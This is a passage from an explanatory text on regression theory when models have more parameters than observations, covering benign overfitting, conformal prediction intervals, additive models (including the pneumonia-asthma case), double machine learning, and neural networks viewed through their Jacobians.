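Economic data resemble this case, since a few common factors drive many published series. Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026), in *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, found the double-descent curve in US data on inflation, personal income, industrial production and unemployment. The datasets have only 100 to 200 series for 200 to 700 time periods, too few for interpolation to work well, so the authors added artificial series generated from an estimated factor model. They prove that as the number of artificial series grows, the method turns into a form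 of ridge regression that compares time periods by their factor values. This form outperformed the standard factor model for at least 92 per cent of the monthly series. They conclude that extra parameters help only because they produce a suitable penalty.

### When fitting noise does little harm

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, determine which features allow a model to fit noisy outcomes exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. The answer depends on the covariance matrix of the features. Any set of features can be rewritten as uncorrelated combinations, or directions, with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ and so on. After setting aside the k directions with the largest variances, they measure the effective number of those that remain in two ways:

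rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …).

If the remaining variances are all equal, both measures are simply the number of remaining directions. If they are unequal, both are smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a certain constant times n. Overfitting is benign if three ratios approach zero as n grows:

1. r₀/n, which means that the total variance of the features is small compared with n times the largest variance. The fit then recovers the signal.
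2. k*/n, which means that there are few important directions compared with observations.
3. n/R, with R taken at k*, which means that there are far more unimportant directions than observations, with similar variances.

The harm done by the noise is σ² times the sum of the second and third ratios, up to constant factors. Three examples with 100 observations show how the conditions work:

| Variances of the directions | r₀/n | k*/n | n/R | Result |
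|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 1 and 10,000 of 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 | Little harm |
| 10,000 of 1 | 100 | 0 | 0.01 | Noise harmless, signal lost |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on | 0.02 | No k* exists | – | Noise harmful |

The theorem does not give the values of its constants, so these numbers only indicate orders of magnitude.

In the first example, the 10,000 weak directions act as a ridge penalty. Together they add about 10 to each diagonal entry of XX′ and little to the others, which shrinks the five strong coefficients almost exactly as ridge regression with λ = 10 would. The shrinkage is about 9 per cent, since 100/(100 + 10) is 0.91. The weak directions fit whatever the five strong ones cannot, and they hardly affect new predictions because the noise is spread thinly over them. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, call this self-induced regularization and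 describe the fitted model as the sum of a simple part that predicts and a spiky part that reproduces the noise.

The conditions are strict when the covariance is fixed and has infinitely many directions, because the kth largest variance must then shrink only slightly faster than 1/k. Many more patterns of variance meet the conditions when the number of directions is large but finite. The theorem also assumes that the features are linear combinations of independent variables without heavy tails, which may not be true of real features.

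Another way to choose among the exact fits is to minimize the sum of the absolute coefficients, which would select (0, 2.5) in the first example. Kur and Pathak (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, study this rule for independent normal features when most of the true coefficients are zero. They confirm an earlier result that its error is about σ²/log(p/n) when p/n is large. As p/n grows, this error approaches zero extremely slowly, while the minimum-norm solution would lose nearly all of the signal. Halving the error requires squaring the ratio of features to observations.

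### What remains of the OLS theorems

A model can predict well even if its coefficients are meaningless. *Benign overfitting beyond prediction* derives versions of the main OLS theorems for the minimum-norm solution. We can illustrate them by giving the first observation a third feature with the value 0 and adding a second observation with features (0, 1, 1) and outcome 3. The minimum-norm solution is then (0.67, 2.17, 0.83).

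**Leaving one observation out.** The classical formula divides each residual by one minus the leverage. With an exact fit, every residual is zero and every leverage is one, so it gives 0/0. The replacement uses the matrix G = (XX′)⁻¹:

dᵢ = (Gy)ᵢ / Gᵢᵢ.

The errors for the two observations are 2 and 1. Refitting confirms this. Without the second observation, the solution is (1, 2, 0), which predicts 2 for that observation instead of 3. Removing an observation projects the full coefficients onto the span of the remaining rows. This guarantee therefore holds exactly for any data in which no row is a linear combination of the others.

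The classical Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem relies on the part of a feature that the other features cannot predict. With p > n, the others usually predict the feature perfectly in the training data, so no such part remains. The new version of the theorem applies to a modified rule, which minimizes the sum of squares of only some coefficients and leaves others, such as the constant or the coefficient of a medical treatment, unpenalized.

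The classical recipe still works for the penalized coefficients. The analyst removes from each penalized feature whatever the unpenalized ones predict and then finds the minimum-norm fit to the remainder. For the unpenalized coefficients, leave-one-out errors take the place of ordinary residuals, and the result is

(T′GT)⁻¹T′Gy,

where T holds the unpenalized features and G is computed from the penalized ones. This requires that the penalized features can fit any outcomes by themselves and that no unpenalized feature is a linear combination of the other unpenalized ones. If we add an unpenalized constant to the model for the two observations, the formula gives it the value 3. If we penalize the constant like the other coefficients, it becomes 1. Both models fit exactly, so the data do not determine the constant, and its value depends on the analyst's choice of penalty.

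**Omitted-variable bias.** With the original single observation, a model that uses only the first feature has a coefficient of 5, while the minimum-norm solution with both features is (1, 2). The slope of the second feature on the first is 2, so the classical formula correctly gives 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Under the same requirements as above, the formula always holds if all three regressions use the minimum-norm solution. With other exact fits, the two sides of the formula must give the same training predictions, but their coefficients can differ.

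The word "bias" no longer quite fits, though, because the longer model's coefficients may themselves be far from the truth. The formula only describes how one solution changes into another.

Jann Spiess and colleagues found a related identity, in which the minimum-norm solution is a weighted average of the p solutions that each leave out one feature. In the example, these solutions are (0, 2.5) and (5, 0), and weighting them by 0.8 and 0.2 gives (1, 2). Each minimum-norm coefficient is therefore a weighted average of coefficients from models that use different features.

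**The Gauss-Markov theorem.** Suppose the true coefficients behind the single observation are (3, 1). They imply an average outcome of 5, as do (1, 2) and (5, 0). In all three cases, the minimum-norm estimates average (1, 2) over repeated outcomes at the same x. This average is the projection of the true coefficients onto the span of the observed rows, and the new theorem covers only this projection. The estimates miss the rest of the true coefficients, which is (2, −1) when the truth is (3, 1), and more outcomes at the same feature values would not reduce this bias.

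The theorem compares the minimum-norm solution with all linear estimators whose training predictions are unbiased, for two kinds of weighted sums of coefficients. If the weights lie in the span of the rows, all these estimators have the same variance, so none is best. If the weights are perpendicular to the rows, the minimum-norm solution has zero variance, but that is because it always estimates such sums as zero, much like the rule that always guesses a slope of 1.

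For weights that mix the two kinds, the minimum-norm solution can have higher variance than another estimator that fits the training data equally well. With one observation at x = (1, 0), the minimum-norm solution estimates the coefficients as (y, 0). An estimator that gives (y, −y) makes the same training prediction, but the sum of its coefficients has zero variance, compared with σ² for the minimum-norm solution. The theorem also holds when the errors have unequal variances, which shows how much weaker its conclusion is than the classical one.

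The classical estimate of the noise variance σ² divides the sum of squared residuals by n − p, but here the sum is zero and the divisor is zero or negative. A replacement estimate divides the sum of squared leave-one-out errors by the sum of (Gᵢⱼ/Gᵢᵢ)² over all i and j. For the two observations, this gives 5/3.16 = 1.58.

The same approach gives an unbiased estimate when n > p, but the estimate is too high on average when there are more features than observations. A leave-one-out error contains both noise and any signal not captured by the other observations, and the formula cannot separate them. If the two outcomes above contained no noise, the estimate would still be 1.58.

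### Simulations

*Benign overfitting beyond prediction* tests these results on two kinds of artificial data. In the "standard normal" design, all features are independent and have equal variance. In the "spiked" design, a few directions have much larger variances than the rest.

The first simulations estimate the average effect of a treatment. In a randomized experiment, an analyst can fit one regression to the treated cases and another to the untreated ones, with features centred on zero, and take the difference between the two constants as the estimated effect. Over 1,000 repetitions, the rule that leaves the constants unpenalized had about the same small bias as a simple difference between group averages, and its estimates varied less, especially in the spiked design. Penalizing the constants as well caused a large bias. Results were similar in simulated observational studies, where the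 effect is the coefficient of a treatment variable. Ridge regression also did well, but cross-validation set its penalties so close to zero that the two methods were practically the same.

The other simulations have 200 features and use the new noise estimate to build 90 per cent confidence intervals for the average outcome of a new case. With normally distributed noise, the intervals contained the true value in the following shares of 10,000 repetitions:

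| Observations | Coverage, standard normal | Average length | Coverage, spiked | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64.4% | 1.6 | 88.6% | 1.3 |
| 100 | 84.9% | 3.6 | 89.5% | 2.9 |
| 175 | 86.9% | 8.4 | 90.6% | 3.9 |
| 200 | 85.9% | 109.6 | 89.9% | 4.3 |

In the standard normal design, the intervals contain the true value too rarely, even though the noise estimate is too high on average. The intervals account for variance but not bias, and the bias is large with 25 observations and 200 independent features because the fit misses seven eighths of the signal. The intervals are extremely long at n = 200 because of the same double-descent peak.

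The spiked design looks far better, which matches the theory of benign overfitting, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Under its stated settings, a row of features has a length of about 1 unless there are many spikes, compared with about 14 in the standard normal design. The true coefficients and the noise are the same size in both designs, so the spiked data contain hardly any signal for the fit to miss, which could explain much of the good coverage. A second set of runs used noise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which has a mean of 0.5, although the theory assumes mean-zero errors.

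### Prediction intervals when every residual is zero

When the model fits the data exactly, the residuals are still orthogonal to the features, but only because they are all zero. They contain no information about how large the errors on new cases will be, and an interval based on them would have zero width.

Leave-one-out errors are one substitute. The jackknife interval extends on each side of the prediction by, say, the 90th percentile of their absolute values. It has no general coverage guarantee and may be too narrow if removing one observation changes the model a lot. The jackknife+, which Rina Barber and colleagues introduced in 2021, also uses the predictions for the new case from n models, each fitted without one of the observations. If the cases are independent draws from one population, a jackknife+ interval with a 90 per cent target is guaranteed at least 80 per cent coverage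 and usually has about 90. For the minimum-norm solution, all n models' predictions can be computed from a single fit.

Split conformal prediction is simpler and has a stronger guarantee, but it holds some of the data out of training. The analyst fits any model to one part of the data and computes its absolute errors on the other part, called the calibration cases. With m calibration cases and a target coverage of 1 − α, let q be the kth smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(m + 1) rounded up. The interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus q.

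Suppose nine calibration cases have errors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.9. For 80 per cent coverage, the rank is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so q is the eighth smallest error, 2.4. If the model predicts 7 for a new case, the interval runs from 4.6 to 9.4. For 95 per cent coverage, the rank would be 10, but there are only nine errors, so the interval would be infinitely wide.

The interval contains the new outcome with a probability of at least 1 − α. This requires only that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new case's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10 among the ten errors. Its rank is therefore at most 8 with a probability of 80 per cent, and in that case it is no larger than the eighth-smallest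 calibration error. The argument does not depend on the model, so it applies equally to OLS, a minimum-norm fit and a neural network, even a badly misspecified one, although a poor model produces wide intervals.

The probability is an average over both calibration sets and new cases. The coverage from a particular calibration set varies around 80%, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points for nine calibration cases and about 1 point for 999.

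Averaging over new cases is the more serious limitation because more data do not remove it. Suppose a model's errors are below 1 for 92 per cent of cases and above 5 for the other 8 per cent, perhaps patients with a rare condition. With many calibration cases and a target of 90 per cent, q will be below 1, so the intervals will contain about 98 per cent of the outcomes in the large group and none in the small one. An analyst who knows each case's group can solve this problem by calibrating the groups separately. But without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage at every value of a continuous feature unless its intervals are uselessly wide, because the data will rarely contain two cases with exactly the same value.

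## Additive and partly linear models

A regression with more features than observations keeps its linear form, but its coefficients lose their meaning. Additive and partly linear models instead relax linearity and keep some of the parts that people can interpret. Additive models keep a separate contribution for each feature but let it follow a curve. Partly linear models keep a single coefficient and fit the rest of the model with any learner, including a neural network.

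### One curve per feature

A generalized additive model (GAM) computes a score

a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ),

where each f is a curve learned from the data. If the outcome is a number, the score is the prediction itself. For a yes-or-no outcome, the score is usually the log odds, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns into a probability.

The classical way to fit the curves is backfitting, as Räz explains. It fits a smooth curve for one feature to whatever the other curves leave unexplained, holding those curves fixed, and cycles through the features until the curves stop changing.

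If an analyst fixes the step locations in advance, a GAM with step-shaped curves fitted by least squares is OLS with one feature per step, and all the OLS guarantees hold for the step heights. Those guarantees fail when the outcomes determine the step locations. For the four points with outcomes 1, 2, 2 and 5, the best curve with a single step rises between x = 2 and x = 3, so the prediction at x = 2 is the average of the first three outcomes. If the last outcome were 2 instead of 5, the best step would lie between x = 0 and x = 1, and the same prediction would be the average of the last three. The weight each outcome receives in a prediction now depends on the outcomes, so the hat matrix and the leave-one-out shortcut no longer apply.

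### The pneumonia model

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted GAMs to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 11 per cent of whom had died. Hospitals could use such a model to admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The data had 46 features, including age, blood tests and earlier illnesses.

The fitting method, boosting, repeatedly fits a very small decision tree to the current errors and adds it to the model. A feature's curve is the sum of the trees that use it. The researchers repeated this on 100 random resamples of the data and averaged the results. They then searched the remaining errors for pairs of features that act together and added the best pairs to the model as two-way tables. Using cross-validation, which tests each choice on held-out data, they selected 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the final model had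 56 terms.

They also fitted a much larger model, with 3,956 features, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives each model's AUC. For pneumonia, this is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
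| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (average of many trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

In the pneumonia model, having asthma lowers the predicted risk of death. A research project in the 1990s had already found this pattern when a program that learned simple rules produced a rule saying the same. The pattern arose because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The pattern in the records was real, but a hospital that relied on it might send home the patients who most needed care.

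Neural networks were the most accurate models in the 1990s project, but the researchers decided not to try them on patients. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, such as retraining it without that feature, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. They used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but anyone could see its asthma weight and change it.

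So the best-known argument for additive models, the asthma example, does not need one. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so a single coefficient shows as much as its two-point curve. Curves matter more for continuous features, where they show patterns that a straight line would hide. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and Caruana and colleagues found that no patient had a recorded value in that range because the records gave normal heart rates as zero. The risk by age was flat up to 50 and then rose, with small jumps at 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, while the second might be an artefact.

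### Editing a curve

Caruana and colleagues describe how an expert can repair the model, either by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. If asthma is not part of any pair, either edit changes the score of every patient with asthma by the same known amount. Setting the term to zero also shifts the scores of all other patients by a small fixed amount, because the model centres each term to average zero over the training patients. An ordinary neural network allows no comparable edit, because no single parameter represents the effect of asthma.

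The data cannot show how high the redrawn term should be, because that would require asthma patients who did not receive intensive care. Testing the edited model on the same records would not help either, because they contain the same treatment effect and would probably make the unedited model look better.

Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as for asthma. Editing the asthma term leaves these terms unchanged. Retraining the model without asthma could make the problem worse, because correlated features would then take over some of asthma's effect, as the formula for omitted-variable bias describes.

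### Which guarantees an additive model keeps

A GAM keeps the guarantee that contributions add up, and each feature's contribution does not depend on the other features unless the model includes pairwise terms. For yes-or-no outcomes, this holds for the score but not for the probability. Being 86 or older adds about 0.35 to the pneumonia score, which raises a risk of 10 per cent to 13.6 per cent and a risk of 50 per cent to 58.7 per cent.

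Additive models lose linear regression's guarantee of one slope per feature. A reader has to look at a feature's whole curve, because its shape in one range implies nothing about its shape in another. This is manageable with 56 terms, but the readmission model has more than 4,000, and Caruana and colleagues show only the six that add most to a particular patient's risk.

Simple standard errors are also lost. The error bars on the pneumonia curves show how much the curves varied between the 100 resamples. The researchers call them "pseudo-errorbars" because such resampling is known to understate the variance. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) recover a formula by making the boosting procedure average the trees instead of adding them. They assume that the outcomes used to set the heights of the steps do not influence where the steps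 are. With many trees, each point on a curve then approaches a weighted sum of the training outcomes. Its standard error is σ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, as for the OLS slope.

Fitting these curves takes more data than fitting straight lines. For a fixed number of features, their squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), compared with 1/n for OLS, so halving the error takes 2.8 times as many observations instead of the twice as many that OLS requires.

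In simulations with 1,000 observations and 5 to 20 features, the new 95 per cent intervals had about 95 per cent coverage, while intervals from refitting an ordinary boosted GAM to resampled data had only 29 to 51 per cent. This comparison may be unfair to resampling. The ordinary model's prediction error rose only from 0.51 to 0.58 as the number of features quadrupled, which suggests that most of the error came from noise in individual outcomes. If coverage was also measured on individual outcomes, intervals meant for the average outcome would necessarily miss many of them. The new method was also less accurate than the ordinary model, with an error of 1.00 against 0.58 for 20 features.

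### Why the curves can be ambiguous

Once a model includes pairs of features, different sets of curves can describe the same function. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show this with two yes-or-no features. Suppose the outcome is 1 if both features are 1, and 0 otherwise. All three rows below give exactly these predictions:

| Constant | Effect of x₁ | Effect of x₂ | Interaction |
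|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 if both are 1 |
| 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 if at least one is 1 |
| −0.25 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 if they are equal, −0.25 if they differ |

From the first row, a reader would conclude that neither feature matters on its own, and from the second that each raises the outcome by 1. Shifting every term so that it averages zero, as the pneumonia model does, does not remove the ambiguity, because the first and third rows both have a version that meets this condition. (Caruana is an author of both papers.)

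Lengerich and colleagues resolve it by counting as an interaction only what the separate curves cannot represent. Their algorithm subtracts each row's average from the interaction table and adds it to the curve of the feature that defines the row, then does the same for the columns. It repeats this until every row and column averages zero. If the four combinations are equally common, the result is the third row of the table above.

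But the averages depend on how common each value is. If x₂ were 1 in 90 per cent of cases, independently of x₁, the effect of x₁ would be 0.9 instead of 0.5, although the function is the same. An additive model with pairwise terms therefore has unique curves only for a given distribution of the features, which the analyst also has to estimate.

Dependence between features causes a similar problem even without pairs. In a linear model, correlation inflates the variance of the coefficients. In an additive model, the problem arises when a curve in one feature can approximate a curve in another, which statisticians call concurvity. Let x₁ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let x₂ = x₁². The two features have zero correlation, so OLS can estimate both slopes without any variance inflation. But an additive model can attribute an effect of x₂ to x₂ itself or to a U-shaped curve in x₁, and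 no amount of data will separate the two. Checking the correlations between features can therefore miss concurvity. Fang and colleagues need an assumption that limits this overlap, and it becomes stricter as the number of features grows.

### One coefficient and a flexible remainder

Often an analyst cares about the effect of one feature and needs the others only as controls. The partly linear model is

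y = θd + g(x) + u,

where d is the feature of interest, x stands for all the others, g can be any function, and the error u averages zero whatever the values of d and x. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, show how to estimate θ when machine learning handles the rest.

Let ℓ(x) be the average of y at a given x, and m(x) the average of d. Taking averages on both sides of the model gives ℓ(x) = θm(x) + g(x). Subtracting this from the model removes g:

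y − ℓ(x) = θ(d − m(x)) + u.

The analyst trains one learner to predict y from x and another to predict d from x, then regresses the first learner's residuals on the second's. The slope estimates θ. This is the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell procedure with arbitrary learners in place of linear regressions.

A more obvious approach would be to estimate g, subtract it from y and regress the remainder on d. The trouble is that the bias of a flexible learner passes straight into the estimate of θ. With residuals on both sides, most of it cancels. Let a be the error of the learner for y at a given x, b the error of the learner for d, and v = d − m(x). Apart from sampling error, the estimate of θ is then off by

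(mean of ab − θ × mean of b²) / (mean of v² + mean of b²).

The bias of the residual method contains only products of the learners' errors. Suppose θ is 2, v and m(x) have mean zero and variance one, and the learners' errors are typically 0.1. The obvious approach can be off by 0.05 and the residual method by 0.03. Halving the errors reduces these figures to 0.025 and 0.0075. Econometricians call this insensitivity to the learners' small errors "orthogonality".

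### Cross-fitting and the confidence interval

The bias formula assumes that a learner's error at an observation is unrelated to that observation's noise. This assumption fails if the learner was trained on the observation, because it will have fitted some of the noise. In the extreme case, the learner interpolates the data, so all the residuals are zero and the estimate of θ is 0/0.

Cross-fitting avoids this. The analyst splits the data into, say, five parts, trains the learners on four, computes residuals for the fifth, and repeats this with each part held out in turn. Each observation's residuals then come from learners that were not trained on it, and every observation is still used for both training and estimation.

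Writing v̂ᵢ for the residual of d and ûᵢ for what remains of y after the final regression, the squared standard error is

Σ v̂ᵢ²ûᵢ² / (Σ v̂ᵢ²)².

This is the sandwich formula for a single slope. The interval of 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate contains θ in 95 per cent of large samples if four main conditions hold:

1. The partly linear model is correct, and the observations are independent.
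2. The controls do not predict d perfectly, so that v varies.
3. The errors of both learners shrink to zero as the sample grows.
4. The typical size of b, multiplied by the sum of the typical sizes of a and b, shrinks faster than 1/√n.

The last condition makes the bias negligible next to the standard error as n grows. It holds if both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which is a much slower rate than the 1/√n of a correct linear regression. With 10,000 observations, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and 1/√n is 0.01, so errors of 0.1 would still be too large in the example above.

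Nobody can verify the fourth condition from the data alone, because the true ℓ and m are unknown, and theorems about particular learners need their own assumptions. The additive model of Fang and colleagues meets the condition if the true functions are additive and not too steep, because its error then shrinks like n^(−1/3). An earlier version of the same boosting method lacks the additive form. With nine features, the guaranteed bound on its squared error shrinks only like n^(−1/10), but the condition requires the squared error to shrink faster than n^(−1/2).

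The condition is easy to meet in a randomized experiment, where m is known and b is zero. Chernozhukov and colleagues reanalyse a trial in Pennsylvania that offered randomly chosen unemployed people a cash bonus for finding a job quickly. They estimate that the bonus shortened unemployment by 7 to 8 per cent, with a standard error of just under 4 percentage points, whichever learner they use.

### Retirement accounts and savings

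The harder example concerns 401(k) plans, the retirement savings accounts that some American employers offer. People whose employer offered one had $19,559 more in net financial assets on average than other people, with a standard error of $1,413. But they also differed in other ways, particularly income. Chernozhukov and colleagues used survey data from 1991 and controlled for income, age, education, family size and five other features. They repeated the estimation with 100 random splits of the data into five parts and reported medians:

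| Learner | Partly linear model | Standard error | Average effect if effects may vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso (linear, with a penalty on absolute coefficients) | $8,187 | $1,558 | $7,170 |
| Single decision tree | $8,871 | $1,418 | $7,993 |
| Random forest | $9,247 | $1,328 | $8,105 |
| Boosted trees | $9,110 | $1,328 | $7,713 |
| Neural network | $9,038 | $1,355 | $7,788 |

The controls remove more than half of the original difference. With the random forest, the 95 per cent interval for the partly linear model runs from about $6,600 to $11,900. The five learners work very differently, yet their estimates lie within about one standard error of one another, as we would expect from the theory.

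The last column comes from a model that lets the effect of eligibility differ between people. Its estimates are about $900 to $1,400 lower. If effects vary, the partly linear estimate is still an average of them, but it gives more weight to people whose eligibility is hard to predict from the controls. A person with a 50 per cent chance of being eligible gets almost three times as much weight as one with a 10 per cent chance.

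The claim that the effect is causal depends on an argument by James Poterba and colleagues that when these plans were new, people chose jobs for the income and other conditions, not for the savings plan. If keen savers looked for employers with a plan, all the estimates would be too high. Agreement between learners does not rule this out, because they all use the same controls.

The method also does not make g interpretable. The 401(k) analysis gives a coefficient with a confidence interval, but a person's predicted savings still come from a forest or a network that nobody can interpret.

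### Linear coefficients that a network corrects

Some recent models keep a coefficient for every feature and let a neural network adjust it. Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, use the form

β₀ + Σ xⱼβⱼ(1 + gⱼ(other features)),

where every feature is scaled to have mean zero and the corrections gⱼ are zero when all the other features are at their means. If only feature j departs from its mean, the model is therefore exactly linear with slope βⱼ.

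For any given network, the corrected features xⱼ(1 + gⱼ) are fixed numbers, so the ridge regression formula gives the best coefficients. Training substitutes this formula into the loss and uses gradient descent only for the network. The usual standard errors do not carry over, because the network was fitted to the same outcomes.

On three artificial problems with 200 training cases each, NIMO had a much lower squared error than the alternatives:

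| Model | 5 features | 10 features | 50 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 3.16 | 3.34 | 13.12 |
| Ordinary neural network | 1.11 | 1.48 | 13.72 |
| Additive model with a network per feature | 3.43 | 5.13 | 16.54 |
| LassoNet, whose network can use only features with a nonzero linear coefficient | 0.08 | 2.61 | 1.74 |
| NIMO | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

Xu and colleagues generated these data from equations much like NIMO's, so NIMO was likely to do well on them. On real data, NIMO was the most accurate method for predicting superconductor properties and about as accurate as the others for diabetes and Boston house prices.

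The coefficients mean less than they seem to. One of the artificial examples is

y = 3x₁(1 + tanh(10x₂)) − 3x₂(1 + sin(−2x₁)),

and NIMO correctly finds a coefficient of 3 for x₁. But with x₁ at its mean, the slope with respect to x₁ is 12 when x₂ is 1 and −6 when x₂ is −1, and both values of x₂ are less than one standard deviation from the mean. The coefficient gives the slope at one point, and a small change in another feature can reverse its sign. In the partly linear model, by contrast, θ is the slope everywhere.

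NIMO also cannot learn y = x₁² + x₂² + x₃², which a GAM could, because a feature's correction may not depend on the feature itself. Adding the squares as extra features solves the problem. NIMO cannot represent a pure product such as x₁x₂ exactly either. The product's slope in each feature is zero at the mean, so both coefficients would have to be zero, and a zero coefficient makes the whole term zero. Correlated features also make the coefficients unstable, as in any linear model. For Boston house prices, access to highways was the most important of 13 features by NIMO's coefficients but only the fourth by the lasso's.

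### Readable models or explained black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that people should use models simple enough to inspect instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. The pneumonia case supports her because a GAM's curves are the model itself, not an approximation of it, and they show every pattern the model has learned, including those nobody thought to ask about. Someone could have tested how the neural network treated asthma by switching that feature on and off, but only after suspecting a problem with it.

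The usual objection to readable models, that they are less accurate, holds on some datasets and not on others. In the hospital data, the GAM with pairs was at least as accurate as the best alternative. Fang and colleagues found that on three public datasets, about wine quality, obesity and air quality, additive models beat linear regression but were less accurate than random forests and boosting, which can use interactions of any kind. On two other problems, without careful tuning, the ranking reversed because ordinary boosting overfitted. An analyst can measure the loss of accuracy by fitting both kinds of model to the data at hand.

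Haufe and colleagues object more fundamentally that people rarely state what interpretations a "glass-box" model is supposed to allow. They also argue that when features are correlated, GAMs mislead in the same way as explanations of black boxes. The sensor model x₁ − x₂ is a GAM, and its second curve slopes down although the second sensor is unrelated to the outcome. They therefore consider the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability misleading, but accept that a model with few features leaves less to investigate.

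This objection is correct about what the curves mean, but the two advantages in the pneumonia case remain. The asthma curve did not reveal that intensive care was the cause, so people had to work that out from what they knew about hospitals. The model let them see exactly which pattern looked wrong and change it. That seems a good reason to accept a small loss of accuracy in a model that decides who gets treatment. It is a much weaker reason when the purpose is to learn how asthma affects pneumonia, since the curve had the wrong sign.

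## A neural network treated as a regression on its gradients

A neural network has no single slope or curve for each feature, and no formula gives its best parameters. But a small change in the parameters changes the predictions almost linearly, so near any given parameter setting the network behaves like a linear regression whose features are the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the parameters. These derivatives form the Jacobian matrix J, which has one row per observation and one column per parameter. J replaces the feature table X, and some of the geometry of OLS carries over.

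### Residuals at a stationary point

Let f(x; θ) be the model's prediction, with parameters θ, and let eᵢ be the residuals. The derivative of the sum of squared errors with respect to parameter θⱼ is

−2 Σ eᵢ ∂f(xᵢ; θ)/∂θⱼ.

At a stationary point, all these derivatives are zero, so J′e = 0. These are the normal equations with J in place of X. A nonlinear model's possible predictions form a curved surface instead of a flat plane, and the columns of J span the plane tangent to this surface at the fitted point. The residuals are perpendicular to that plane.

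A model with one parameter shows what this guarantees and what it doesn't. Let f(x) = θ²x, and fit it to the points (1, 1) and (2, 3). The sum of squared errors is 10 − 14θ² + 5θ⁴, whose derivative, 4θ(5θ² − 7), is zero at three values of θ:

| θ | Predictions | Residuals | Jacobian | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.183 | 1.4, 2.8 | −0.4, 0.2 | 2.37, 4.73 | 0.2 |
| −1.183 | 1.4, 2.8 | −0.4, 0.2 | −2.37, −4.73 | 0.2 |
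| 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 10 |

At the first two values, the residuals are orthogonal to the Jacobian and to x, since −0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0. At θ = 0 the Jacobian is zero, so any residuals are orthogonal to it. This fit is a local maximum of the error, and gradient descent started at any other point would move away from it. But if the outcomes were −1 and −3, θ = 0 would be the best fit, because θ² cannot be negative. Its residuals, −1 and −3, would not be orthogonal to x.

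The solution is also no longer unique. The values 1.183 and −1.183 give the same function, and their average, 0, fits worse than either. θ also lacks the fixed meaning of a coefficient, since raising it by 1 increases the slope by 3 when it starts at 1 but lowers the slope by 3 when it starts at −2. The best function is still unique in this model, but larger networks can have many stationary points with different predictions.

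### The last layer

Most networks end in a linear layer, which computes

f(x) = c + a₁h₁(x) + a₂h₂(x) + …,

where the h's are features that the earlier layers have learned. The derivative with respect to a weight aₖ is hₖ(x), and the derivative with respect to c is 1. At a stationary point the residuals therefore sum to zero and are orthogonal to every last-layer feature. They are orthogonal to the predictions as well, because these are a weighted sum of the same features, so Pythagoras' theorem still splits the squared outcomes into squared predictions and squared residuals. The same orthogonality holds for classifiers trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, if the residual is the outcome minus the predicted probability.

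The residuals need not be orthogonal to the inputs, however. Consider a network with one hidden unit,

f(x) = c + a max(0, wx + b),

and the four points with x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and outcomes 1, 2, 2, 5. The best fit is flat at 1.5 up to x = 1.83 and then rises by 3 per unit. Its squared error is 0.5, compared with 1.8 for the OLS line. The residuals are −0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. They sum to zero and are orthogonal to the learned feature, which is zero at the first two points, but their products with x add up to 0.5. A straight line could still explain part of what the network left over.

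Weight decay, a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared parameters, changes the condition for the last layer to

Σ eᵢhₖ(xᵢ) = λaₖ.

Ridge regression has the same property, so the features with the largest weights are the ones most strongly related to the remaining errors. In the one-parameter model, a penalty with λ = 1 lowers the slope from 1.4 to 1.3. The residuals become −0.3 and 0.4, and their products with x add up to 0.5 instead of zero.

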